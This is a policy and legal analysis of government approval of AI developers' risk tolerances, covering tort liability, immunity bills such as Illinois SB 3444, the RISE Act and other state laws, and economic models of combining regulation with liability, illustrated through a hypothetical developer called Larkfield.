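# Government Approval of AI Developers' Risk Levels: Liability Shields, Regulatory Capture and Incentives to Reduce Risk

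## What it means for a government to approve a developer's risk level

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. Most of these companies publish a safety framework, a document that lists the catastrophic risks they test their models for, the thresholds at which they act, and the actions they take. Each framework reflects a risk tolerance, which is the level of risk the company treats as acceptable, whether stated as a number or in words. Companies currently choose this level themselves. Some proposals would add a step called ratification, in which a government formally approves the risk tolerance that a developer has proposed. People disagree about the effects of approval, which might protect the developer in lawsuits over harm or bind it to a public limit that it could no longer change on its own.

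### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, is an example of a developer setting its own thresholds. One threshold covers AI systems that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Another covers systems that could substitute for the few hundred specialists whose skills are now the main barrier to inventing new weapons of that kind. The threshold for automated research depends partly on whether models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. These thresholds measure what a model can do, not the probability of disaster. The company does promise reports on the risk itself, explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify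 the dangers.

Anthropic has also changed its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an Oxford-based research non-profit, notes that the first version of the policy set out the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level" and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, arguing that one developer's pause could let the least careful companies set the pace. Anthropic (2026) records in its version history that it also revised the threshold for novel weapons in May. It did not need a regulator's approval for any of these changes. Other developers make more use of figures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, singles out xAI and Magic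 for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, though a benchmark score does not specify how much risk the public should bear.

No government in the United States or the European Union yet approves a numeric risk tolerance for a frontier model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frontier AI frameworks through June 2026, including six state bills and the EU's code of practice. Four duties are common to all nine: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks, and reducing them. Submitting a risk level for approval is not one of them. California's SB 53 gives the developer's framework legal force, but the developer still writes it. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, put the maximum fine for a developer that breaks its own framework at $1 million per violation.

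Federal policy is looser. When the White House announced an accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the industry rather than regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The six signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January 2027. These pledges are voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

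Anthropic would eventually like others to make these judgments. It writes in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which of those arguments are adequate. This is fairly close to asking for approval, though of a safety argument more than of a numerical risk level.

### Setting, ratifying, checking the method, licensing a judge

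"Approval" can refer to several different arrangements. Suppose a developer called Larkfield has a model that writes software, and the risk is that criminals use it for a cyberattack costing $1 billion.

A government could set the level itself, through a statute or agency rule that limits the chance of such an attack to 1% a year. Larkfield would have to stay within that limit whatever it would have preferred. With ratification, Larkfield proposes 1%, and the agency reviews the proposal and signs it. The figure may be the same in both cases, but under ratification the company writes the first draft, which probably matters a lot when the company knows far more about the model than the agency does.

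A government could also approve a developer's method for estimating risk, rather than the estimate itself. The agency would examine the tests, data and assumptions Larkfield uses to estimate the chance of an attack, then accept whatever estimate the method produces. Bank supervisors treat some banks' own risk models this way. Or the government could license private bodies to assess developers' safety measures. California's SB 813 and the federal FRONTIER Act both take this approach, and the licensed bodies are called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

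The form of approval does not determine its effect in court. A legislature could let a ratified level, an approved method or an IVO's certificate end a lawsuit, or it could give any of them no weight. The legal effect therefore needs separate treatment, and it can be understood only by comparison with the lawsuit that a victim could bring now.

### Suing a developer today

Suppose criminals use Larkfield's model to build a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The worm shuts down a hospital group, a patient dies, and her family sues. Among the documents Larkfield must hand over before trial, the family finds a memo. Larkfield's engineers had estimated the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack at 0.8%. They had designed a filter that would have cut that chance to 0.3% for $1 million a year, but management left it out.

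The family would rely on tort law, the largely judge-made state law under which injured people sue for compensation. Its default claim is negligence. The family must prove that Larkfield owed a duty of care to people whom its model foreseeably put at risk, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the death, and that they suffered a loss the law compensates. On reasonable care there is a standard formula, which Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, writes as

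B < PL

where B is the burden of a precaution and PL is the expected harm it would prevent, meaning the probability of the harm times its size. If the burden is the smaller of the two, reasonable care requires the precaution. Larkfield's filter would have removed half a percentage point of risk from a $1 billion loss, which comes to $5 million a year, for $1 million. On that point the family has a strong case.

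Causation is harder to prove, because the family has to link the worm to this particular model and show that the filter would have stopped the criminals. Another obstacle is that someone else committed the crime. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts tend to treat a third party's misuse as breaking the chain of liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies have publicly acknowledged the possibility of serious misuse, which makes that defense harder for them to use. Still, courts have sometimes protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, and states may well differ in how they treat AI.

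The second route is product liability, which makes the seller of a defective product liable for the harm that the defect causes. A product can be defective because it was made incorrectly, because its design was unsafe, or because its warnings were inadequate. The seller is liable for a manufacturing flaw even if it took care to avoid one. The family would attack the design here, which is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and the filter is such an alternative. This test for designs involves much the same calculation as negligence.

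For product liability to apply, a court has to accept that an AI model is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues judged that the most common answer for software was no, unless it came inside a physical object. The question remains unsettled. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a wrongful death suit against Character.AI and Google, with both negligence and product liability claims, that a federal judge refused to dismiss. The suit concerned a 14-year-old's suicide after he had formed an intense bond with a chatbot. That is very different from a mass-casualty accident, and there is little or no case law on general-purpose frontier models.

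### The ordinary rule on compliance

Now add ratification. A federal agency had approved Larkfield's 1% tolerance, and at 0.8% the company was inside it. How much does that help?

Complying with a safety rule usually helps a manufacturer somewhat if it is sued. The best-known statement of this principle is section 4(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement summarizes state case law, and courts often follow it, though they don't have to. Under section 4(b), a court may consider a product's compliance with a safety statute or regulation, but compliance "does not preclude as a matter of law a finding of product defect". Breaking a safety rule has a much stronger effect, because section 4(a) makes a non-compliant product defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant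 to reduce. Negligence law treats compliance the same way, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practicing lawyers, gives this as the current position.

The usual justification is that most safety rules set a floor, a minimum that other law may exceed, rather than a ceiling, a level beyond which nobody can demand more. The New Mexico Supreme Court treated aircraft rules as a floor in a case about Thomas Brooks, who died in 1988 when a 1968 plane without shoulder harnesses crashed. The court let his widow pursue her design claim without showing that the manufacturer had violated any regulation that applied to the plane.

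As an exception, comment e to section 4 allows a court to treat compliance as conclusive when the standard is recent, addresses the very issue in the case, and came from a process that was "full, fair, and thorough" and drew on substantial expertise. Under the same comment, compliance deserves little or no weight if someone gave the agency false information or withheld information it needed, whether the agency wrote a standard or approved a product. This caveat could matter a good deal for frontier AI, because an agency approving a developer's risk tolerance would depend heavily on the developer's own tests.

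A risk tolerance also fits poorly with negligence law, because it caps the total risk that remains, while courts judge negligence one precaution at a time. Larkfield's risk was under 1% even without the filter, so a jury could accept the agency's figure and still find that leaving out a cheap filter was careless.

### Six legal effects, from none to preemption

Legislatures and courts can give approval more or less force than the ordinary rule does. The more force they give it, the harder the family's case becomes.

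At the lowest level, approval has *no effect*. Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* reports that in late 2023 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court broadly declared compliance evidence inadmissible in product liability cases, which puts the state in a small minority. A jury there would see Larkfield's memo but would not be told about the agency's letter. At the next level, which is the ordinary rule, approval is *evidence of care*. Larkfield shows the jury the letter, the family shows it the memo, and the jury weighs the two.

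A *rebuttable presumption* would give Larkfield an advantage in that contest. Under a Colorado statute that Geistfeld cites, the law presumes that a product is not defective if it complied with a federal or state safety rule. The family would have to bring enough evidence to overcome that presumption. The memo might be enough, but a family without one would probably lose.

An *affirmative defense* lets the developer win by proving certain facts, even if the family has proved everything else. The relevant one here is the regulatory compliance defense, the argument that a firm that met the official standard should not be liable. Geistfeld argues that courts should accept it as a complete defense when the regulator considered all the relevant risks and precautions and tried to set the best level of safety rather than a minimum. Suppose the agency had examined Larkfield's filter, counted the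 legitimate programming work it would block, and put the true burden at $8 million a year. Since $5 million is less than $8 million, the agency would already have decided that the filter was not worth having, and a court that deferred to it would reject the claim.

But the defense applies only while the facts the agency considered stay the same. If a more accurate filter costing $1 million appeared after the approval, the agency would not have ruled on it, and Larkfield could be liable for not adopting it. Geistfeld says the same of precautions that have since become cheaper and risks that nobody knew about at the time. AI models and their safeguards change within months, so an approval might not support this defense for long, unless the legislature wrote a broader defense that required only holding the approval.

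Under *immunity*, a statute bars the claim if Larkfield met the statute's conditions, and the jury doesn't decide whether Larkfield took enough care. If a judge can decide at the outset whether the conditions were met, the case may end before Larkfield has to hand over any documents, in which case the memo stays hidden. Illinois SB 3444 is one of several bills that would offer AI developers immunity. An immunity that a firm earns by meeting stated conditions is a form of safe harbor. A "liability shield" is any rule that bars or weakens lawsuits against a firm over harm it caused.

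The strongest protection approval could give a developer is *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law, sometimes including the right to sue under it. A state's immunity statute covers only claims governed by that state's law, but preemption would stop the family's tort claim in every state, and no state legislature could restore it. Federal law preempts state law when Congress expressly says so, when the two conflict, or when Congress has reserved the whole area for federal law. Federal safety statutes rarely provide compensation for injured people, so a family that loses its state claim may have no other claim to bring.

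Congress often does not say whether a safety statute displaces state lawsuits, so courts have to infer it, and the case law is unsettled. If a federal law had an agency ratify developers' risk tolerances but did not mention lawsuits, courts could treat the agency's approval only as evidence or hold that it bars the claims, and developers and victims might wait years to learn which.

### What is in dispute

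The most direct objection to ratification is that developers would use a government's approval as a shield against lawsuits from people they had harmed. A second worry is regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Capture is an obvious risk when a company proposes its own level to an agency that relies on the company's expertise. van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that many courts across many states are harder to lobby than one central agency, though they add that rich companies can influence tort law too. A third worry is that approval would remove the legal incentive to reduce risk further. Larkfield at 0.8%, for example, would have no legal reason to buy the filter. van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even a conditional shield could stop safety practice from improving while the field is still learning.

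Supporters of public limits answer that the present arrangement is weaker. Anthropic could revise its weapons threshold in May 2026 without asking anybody. Changing a ratified threshold would require the government's consent, and outsiders would have a fixed standard to hold the company to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that clear public standards and independent checks on developers' safety claims can strengthen accountability, though it does not propose ratification.

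Governments have approved risk levels, safety assessments and products in other industries for decades, so these claims can be tested against that record. The important facts in each case are who proposed the level, who approved it, what effect the approval had in court, and whether the risk later rose or fell.

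## Illinois SB 3444 and other bills offering AI developers immunity

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), better known as SB 3444, would have protected AI developers from liability for the worst disasters their models could cause. Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, filed the short bill in February 2026. Its immunity was close to the shield that critics of ratification fear, but a developer could have earned it without any government ratifying its risk tolerance.

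### What counts as a critical harm

The immunity applies only to "critical harm", which means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

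Larkfield's hospital worm would probably fall outside this definition even if it did $1 billion of damage, because criminals directed the attack and a worm is not one of the listed weapons. But the shield could apply if a Larkfield agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) wrote and released the worm without anyone directing it.

In that case, if the worm does $900 million of damage, ordinary law applies and Larkfield can be liable for the full amount if it was careless, but if the damage comes to $1.1 billion, Larkfield owes nothing unless it was reckless. Larkfield's filter was meant to prevent billion-dollar attacks, so under SB 3444 the threat of a lawsuit would give the company little reason to pay for it.

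It is also unclear how to count the 100 people. The definition does not require the deaths and injuries to come from a single incident, so a developer might try to add up the casualties from several smaller disasters to reach the threshold.

The bill covers any developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million in computing costs. According to *Wired*, as reported by PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, this would probably include OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta.

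### Immunity for ordinary carelessness

A developer keeps the immunity if it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" the harm and met the bill's publication requirements. Negligence alone does not remove the immunity.

SB 3444 doesn't define recklessness. In tort law it usually means going ahead despite a serious risk that the defendant knew about, or that known facts made obvious, when the burden of avoiding the risk was small compared with the risk itself. Larkfield's memo might be enough to prove recklessness, since its engineers had estimated both the risk and the price of the filter. Larkfield would answer that it had tested the model, published a threshold of 1%, and stayed below it. That answer is somewhat persuasive, because a company with a threshold has at least thought about the risk. The family would also have to allege recklessness before seeing the memo, and if the court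 dismissed the case early, the memo would stay hidden.

Now suppose that Larkfield's engineers never looked for a filter, although any competent developer would have. This is ordinary negligence, but the family loses because nobody at the company consciously disregarded a danger. The rule is therefore harsher on a developer that studies a danger and fails to act than on one that never studies it. The bill's testing provisions give developers some encouragement to study dangers, but they only call for a summary of whatever tests the developer has chosen to run.

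Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that intent or recklessness is an unusual standard for highly dangerous activities. She said the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind in such cases, and that it would be very hard to prove a company did something intentionally with AI.

### Thresholds that nobody else has to accept

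To qualify for the immunity, a developer must publish a safety and security protocol and follow it before releasing the model. At release, it must also publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments and how it responded to them. The protocol must summarize, at a high level, the developer's tests, mitigations, cybersecurity and use of outside assessors, among other things. It must also give the "thresholds used by the developer" to decide whether a model poses a critical risk, and illustrate what the developer *may* do if a model reaches one.

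Larkfield could meet the requirement by writing a threshold of 1% into its protocol, or 5%, or by describing the threshold in words. No agency has to receive or approve the protocol, and no auditor has to check it. A court would look at the protocol only after a disaster, and under the bill it would ask whether the protocol contained a threshold and whether Larkfield had followed the protocol. It would not consider whether the threshold was too high, except perhaps as evidence of recklessness. A loose protocol is easier to follow than a strict one, so a developer that wanted to be sure of its immunity would have a reason to promise less.

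The wording has other gaps. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor deployed models, but the developer has to adhere to it "prior to the release" of the model. On a literal reading, a company that stopped monitoring the day after release would keep its immunity. Neither publication requirement applies if the developer doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated. Developers may also redact trade secrets and proprietary information without explaining why.

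### Two shortcuts to compliance

Section 10(b) offers two other ways to satisfy the publication requirements, both open to developers that have already produced a similar protocol. A developer can agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the article on codes of practice for general-purpose AI. Or it can enter an agreement with a federal agency under which the agency gets access to the developer's models and help evaluating them for dangers such as cyber and biological risks, and the government can release information about its evaluations of public models.

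This second option comes closest to government approval, but the developer only has to sign the agreement. The agency could test Larkfield's agent, conclude it was dangerous and tell the company so, and the bill would still deem Larkfield compliant. Likewise, a developer qualifies under the European option by agreeing to be bound, and the bill does not also require it to keep to the agreement.

A developer that signs an agreement with a federal agency must certify this to the state attorney general. A materially false certification would violate the act, though the bill sets no penalty. A larger ambiguity is whether signing protects a developer that was reckless. The bill deems developers that sign to have complied with all of subsection (a), which contains the recklessness exception as well as the publication requirements, so a reckless developer could argue that it is protected. A court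 would more likely apply the provision only to the publication requirements, as the bill's official synopsis does.

OpenAI had promoted this kind of recognition before, in an August 2025 letter from its chief global affairs officer to California's governor (Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

### OpenAI's support and its retreat

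Cunningham was well placed to advance the bill because he also chaired the Senate subcommittee that held hearings on AI legislation that April (Cutinello (2026), *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). He called SB 3444 "an initiative of OpenAI", according to *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* in Transformer, a weekly publication on AI policy.

Caitlin Niedermeyer, of OpenAI's global affairs team, testified for the bill. She argued against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" that could cause friction without making anyone much safer, and said state laws could work if they moved toward a common federal system. A company spokesperson said such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. As PPC Land relays them from *Wired*, neither statement gives a reason for excusing negligence.

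Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills that would increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible", saying developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance instead, which would give insurers a reason to estimate the risks.

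Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said his organization had asked people in Illinois whether AI companies should be exempt from liability, and that 90% opposed it. He was paraphrasing the question and gave no sample size. Respondents may have been thinking of a blanket exemption, while SB 3444 offered a conditional one for a particular class of disasters. The poll is decent evidence that exempting AI companies from liability was unpopular, but not of how voters would have judged the bill.

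Even Cunningham wrote to *Politico* in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. In May, Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the safe harbor, had been silent about it, and had backed SB 3444 because the bill helped to coordinate state and national safety standards.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444. The bill makes publishing a protocol a condition of immunity, and without the immunity it would not require developers to publish anything. Apart from the immunity, then, the bill contained little safety regulation for OpenAI to support.

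The bill never reached a vote. The Senate extended its deadline four times and then, on 22 May 2026, sent it back to the Assignments committee (Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026)). It could in principle be revived before the legislature's term ends in January 2027, but its best-known corporate supporter has abandoned its main provision.

### What Illinois passed instead

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which grew out of one that Anthropic had supported in April. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework from January 2028, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private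 citizens cannot sue for a violation of the act itself.

The family keeps every other claim it had. Under Section 30, the act does not relieve anyone of duties under other law and does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The family's negligence and product liability claims against Larkfield would go ahead as they would without SB 315, but both sides would have more evidence, because Larkfield must publish a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The family would show the jury any finding that the company had departed from its framework, and Larkfield would use a clean audit in its defense.

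A clean audit would not prove that the risk was acceptable. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audits confirm compliance with the companies' own standards. Larkfield still picks its thresholds under SB 315, as it would have under SB 3444, and no official has to approve them. Unlike under SB 3444, though, following them doesn't stop a lawsuit.

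### Immunity for errors in professional work

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, a federal bill introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, would give developers more limited immunity. It would cover AI errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. The professional must hold a license, owe the client a duty of care, and exercise independent judgment. Doctors and lawyers would qualify, but most software engineers would not because they don't need a license.

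Suppose a doctor asks a model for a drug dose, the model gives ten times the right amount, and the patient dies. If the developer had met the bill's conditions, the patient's family could not sue the developer. They could still sue the doctor for malpractice, since the bill does not protect the professional. The rationale is roughly that the doctor is the last person able to catch the mistake. That reasoning fails if a careful doctor would also have missed the error. The doctor would not have been negligent and the developer would be immune, so the family would probably get nothing.

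In return, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment. The model card is a technical document covering matters such as training data, tests and limitations. The specification includes the hidden instructions that shape the product's behavior, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to the people who rate the model's answers. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also tell professionals about the product's known failures and the uses it is suitable for.

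The bill deals with new information better than SB 3444 does. A developer has 30 days to update these documents after it releases a new version or discovers a material new way for the product to fail. If it misses the deadline and the omission causes a later injury, it loses immunity for that injury. The bill gives no immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct but, like SB 3444, it does protect developers who are negligent.

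Nobody sets or approves a risk level under the RISE Act. For quality, it requires a model card to be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, so the industry decides how good a card needs to be. The immunity is powerful because the bill expressly preempts state claims, except those based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work. The immunity would not help Larkfield in the hospital case, because no professional was using the agent to serve a client. The bill was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress had not enacted it by then.

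### Defenses in Texas and Colorado

Texas and Colorado chose weaker protections and applied them to different disputes. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging people to harm themselves. A company accused of a violation has an affirmative defense if it discovered the problem through an internal review while substantially following a recognized risk framework, such as the one the act names from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.

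Following NIST's framework is a weak substitute for an approved risk tolerance. The framework describes how an organization should identify, measure and manage AI risks, but NIST deliberately lets each organization decide how much risk is acceptable. A company could follow the framework carefully and still accept a level of risk that most people would find alarming.

The defense applies only to claims under the act, which only the Texas attorney general can bring. If a family sued Larkfield for negligence, Larkfield could not use the defense.

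Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. A developer that met the act's documentation and disclosure duties would get a rebuttable presumption that it had taken such care. A company that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's framework or a comparable one would also have an affirmative defense. As in Texas, these protections applied only against the attorney general, not in private lawsuits.

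The Colorado presumption would have been a useful test of whether a moderate legal advantage makes developers more careful or only better at documenting compliance, but it never took effect. Legislators postponed the act from February to the end of June 2026, and the governor signed a replacement in May, as Transformer reported.

### What the White House asked of Congress

In March 2026 the White House published a national AI framework in which it asked Congress to override many state AI laws. It argued that states should not regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". The framework's recommendations do not have the force of law, according to PPC Land.

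The recommendation most relevant to liability is that states should not be able to penalize a developer when a third party uses its model to break the law. That happened in the original Larkfield case, in which criminals used the model to build the worm. The framework would also let states keep enforcing laws that apply to everyone, including fraud and consumer protection laws.

Negligence law applies to everyone too, so it is unclear what would happen to the family's lawsuit. If "penalize" means only fines, the suit could proceed. If it also covers damages, federal law would block the claim in every state, and Larkfield would get this protection without having had to publish a protocol, follow a framework or submit to a test. Congress would have to specify which meaning applies when it wrote the statute.

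The measures compare as follows.

| Measure | What earns the protection | Legal effect | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 3444 (stalled bill) | Publishing and following the developer's own protocol, or a substitute agreement | Immunity | Critical harms, unless intentional or reckless |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | No protection on offer | Ordinary rule, with compliance at most evidence of care | Existing lawsuits continue |
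| RISE Act (federal bill) | Publishing technical documents and keeping them current | Immunity and preemption | Errors in licensed professionals' work |
| Texas act (law) | Finding a violation internally while following a recognized framework | Affirmative defense | Attorney general's cases only |
| Colorado act of 2024 (replaced) | Meeting the act's duties, or fixing a violation while following a framework | Rebuttable presumption or affirmative defense | Attorney general's cases only |
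| White House framework (recommendation) | No stated condition | Preemption | State penalties for third parties' crimes, perhaps including damages |

### How good is the case for a shield?

Supporters of these protections reasonably complain that the law on AI liability is unsettled. According to the findings in the RISE Act, this uncertainty has slowed the responsible use of AI in professional services. A firm could plan around clear requirements if it knew that meeting them would protect it from liability.

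SB 3444 would not have given developers much of this certainty. They could not have known whether the immunity applied until someone had counted the injuries and damage, and the bill does not define "serious injury." Lawyers would also have fought over what counts as meaningful human intervention and when two models are materially different. A catastrophe would probably injure people in many states, and Illinois could not extinguish claims governed by another state's law. The RISE Act would provide more certainty because it is federal and covers a narrower set of cases.

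OpenAI's argument for a single standard is stronger, since satisfying fifty versions of the same safety rule would waste effort that could go into safety. SB 3444 would have helped by accepting European commitments, federal agreements and compliance with similar laws in other states. But developers don't need immunity to get a single standard. SB 315 takes away no one's right to sue, and it also lets developers comply through federal rules if those rules include independent audits and incident reporting at least roughly as demanding as Illinois's own. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rules has violated the Illinois act as well.

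All of SB 3444 would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. The immunity would presumably have ended too, so developers would have had the most protection from lawsuits while federal regulation was weakest.

A legislature might reasonably offer some legal protection in exchange for disclosure it couldn't get otherwise, but Illinois could require disclosure without offering immunity. California's SB 53 already required large developers to publish safety frameworks when Cunningham filed his bill, so Illinois would have granted immunity in exchange for documents that the largest companies already had to produce. Five months later, Illinois had a law requiring publication and outside audits, backed by fines. The RISE Act would grant protection in exchange for more unusual information, including hidden instructions and the guidance given to human raters,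 so it at least offers a real trade. Whether that trade is good depends on whether the disclosures would prevent more injuries than would result from developers no longer having to pay for their carelessness.

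## The economics of combining safety regulation with liability

SB 3444 would have removed the threat of a negligence suit without setting a public limit in its place, which ratification would at least do. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how well a safety rule that applies before an accident (ex ante regulation) can replace the threat of damages after one (ex post liability), and when using both works better. Their models are simple and mostly predate modern AI, but they show fairly clearly when a liability shield would raise risk and when it would change little.

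### Who knows the risk, and who can pay for it

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) gives the example of someone who chops down a tree in his backyard and hits a neighbor's garage. Lawsuits handle that risk well because he knows more about the tree than any official could, can probably pay for the damage, and is easy to identify. Regulation is better suited to a dam collapse, which may cost more than the dam's owner has, and to lung cancer, which may be impossible to trace to its source. Lawsuits also cost less to run,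 because courts act only after someone is harmed, whereas a regulator has to check firms that would never have had an accident.

For frontier AI, the four points conflict. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which favors liability. But a catastrophe could cost more than a developer owns, and victims may not know whom to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a woman whose bank login is stolen with an AI system's help and who never learns that AI was involved. Running costs probably matter less than usual, since an agency would have only a handful of frontier developers to inspect.

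### Why a low standard can be the right one

In Shavell's model, each firm spends x on care, and this spending lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants the lowest possible total of x + p(x)h, so a firm that could do more harm should spend more. Under liability alone, victims sue with probability q and the firm can pay no more than its assets y, so it minimizes

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

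Under liability alone, a firm spends too little on safety unless every victim sues and the firm can pay in full. Under regulation alone, the regulator knows how harm varies across the industry but not how dangerous each firm is. It therefore has to set a single standard, and the best one suits a firm of average danger. Safer firms then spend too much and more dangerous firms too little.

When regulation and liability both apply, each firm spends on safety either what the standard requires or what the threat of a lawsuit makes worthwhile, whichever is greater. The more dangerous firms exceed the standard, so the regulator can lower it and spare the safer firms some wasted expense.

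Shavell calculates the best standard for firms that could each do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard makes every firm spend $86.12 on care. If each firm has assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, the best standard falls to $70, and it only affects firms that would do less than about $13,000 of harm. But if each firm has $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make any firm take more care than the standard requires, so liability adds nothing and the best standard is again $86.12.

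Combining safety regulation with liability works better than using either alone when lawsuits deter imperfectly but still deter a good deal. If every victim sued and every firm could pay, liability alone would be best. The basic model assumes that firms know their own risks. In an extension, the regulator knows something about the danger that firms don't, as an agency with intelligence about hostile hackers might. The safety standard should then be higher if firms underestimate the danger, and it may be unnecessary if they overestimate it.

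The model also assumes that a firm can still be liable even if it meets the standard, as is ordinarily the case. A low standard is acceptable in the model only because the threat of lawsuits leads dangerous firms to take more precautions than the standard requires. If a legislature gave immunity to firms that met the low standard, it would remove that incentive, and the standard would no longer be acceptable.

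Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that Shavell's result depends on courts repeating the same error. If only half of victims sue, courts could double the damages in the cases they hear, and each firm would then expect to pay for all the harm it causes, up to the limit of its wealth. Schmitz proves that with damages set this way, and with equally wealthy firms, combining regulation and liability is never better than using the more effective one alone, which is regulation if the firms are poor and liability if they are rich.

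Combining regulation with liability can again be better than using either alone when firms differ in wealth. Schmitz's proof requires some firms poor enough that regulation would work better for them, others rich enough that liability would, and a sufficiently large share of poor ones. The poor firms then take the care the standard requires, while the threat of lawsuits leads many of the rich ones to take more. As in Shavell's model, the best standard is lower than it would be without lawsuits. But if the regulator could set a different standard for each level of wealth, it would regulate the poor firms and leave the rich ones entirely to the courts.

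### A $100 billion disaster

Suppose Larkfield's next model could cause a disaster costing $100 billion, and the company can choose among four levels of safety spending.

| Yearly safety spending | Yearly probability of disaster | Expected harm per year | Spending plus expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 1% | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| $200 million | 0.5% | $500 million | $700 million |
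| $500 million | 0.1% | $100 million | $600 million |
| $560 million | 0.02% | $20 million | $580 million |

A risk level of 0.02% is best for society. Strict liability would make Larkfield pay for the harm however careful it had been. If Larkfield could pay the full $100 billion, it would also choose 0.02%, because the last column would be its own expected cost.

Now suppose the government approves a risk of 0.5% and gives Larkfield immunity as long as it stays within that level. Larkfield spends only the $200 million needed to meet it. Compared with full liability, Larkfield saves $380 million a year, but a disaster is 25 times as likely and society's total cost is $120 million a year higher. The victims bear an uncompensated expected loss of $500 million a year.

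But Larkfield might not have been able to pay $100 billion. A company that cannot pay the full damages for a harm is called judgment-proof, and liability does not fully deter it. Suppose Larkfield can pay at most A, including its insurance. Spending the first $200 million lowers the probability of harm by half a percentage point, which saves Larkfield at least $200 million in expected damages only if A is at least $40 billion. Below that, it spends nothing. Between $40 billion and $75 billion, it reduces the risk to 0.5%, and above $75 billion, to 0.02%. The table below shows the risk that companies would choose depending on how much they can pay.

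| Most the company can pay | Liability alone | Approved minimum of 0.5%, with liability | Approved minimum of 0.5%, with immunity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $60 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $100 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.5% |

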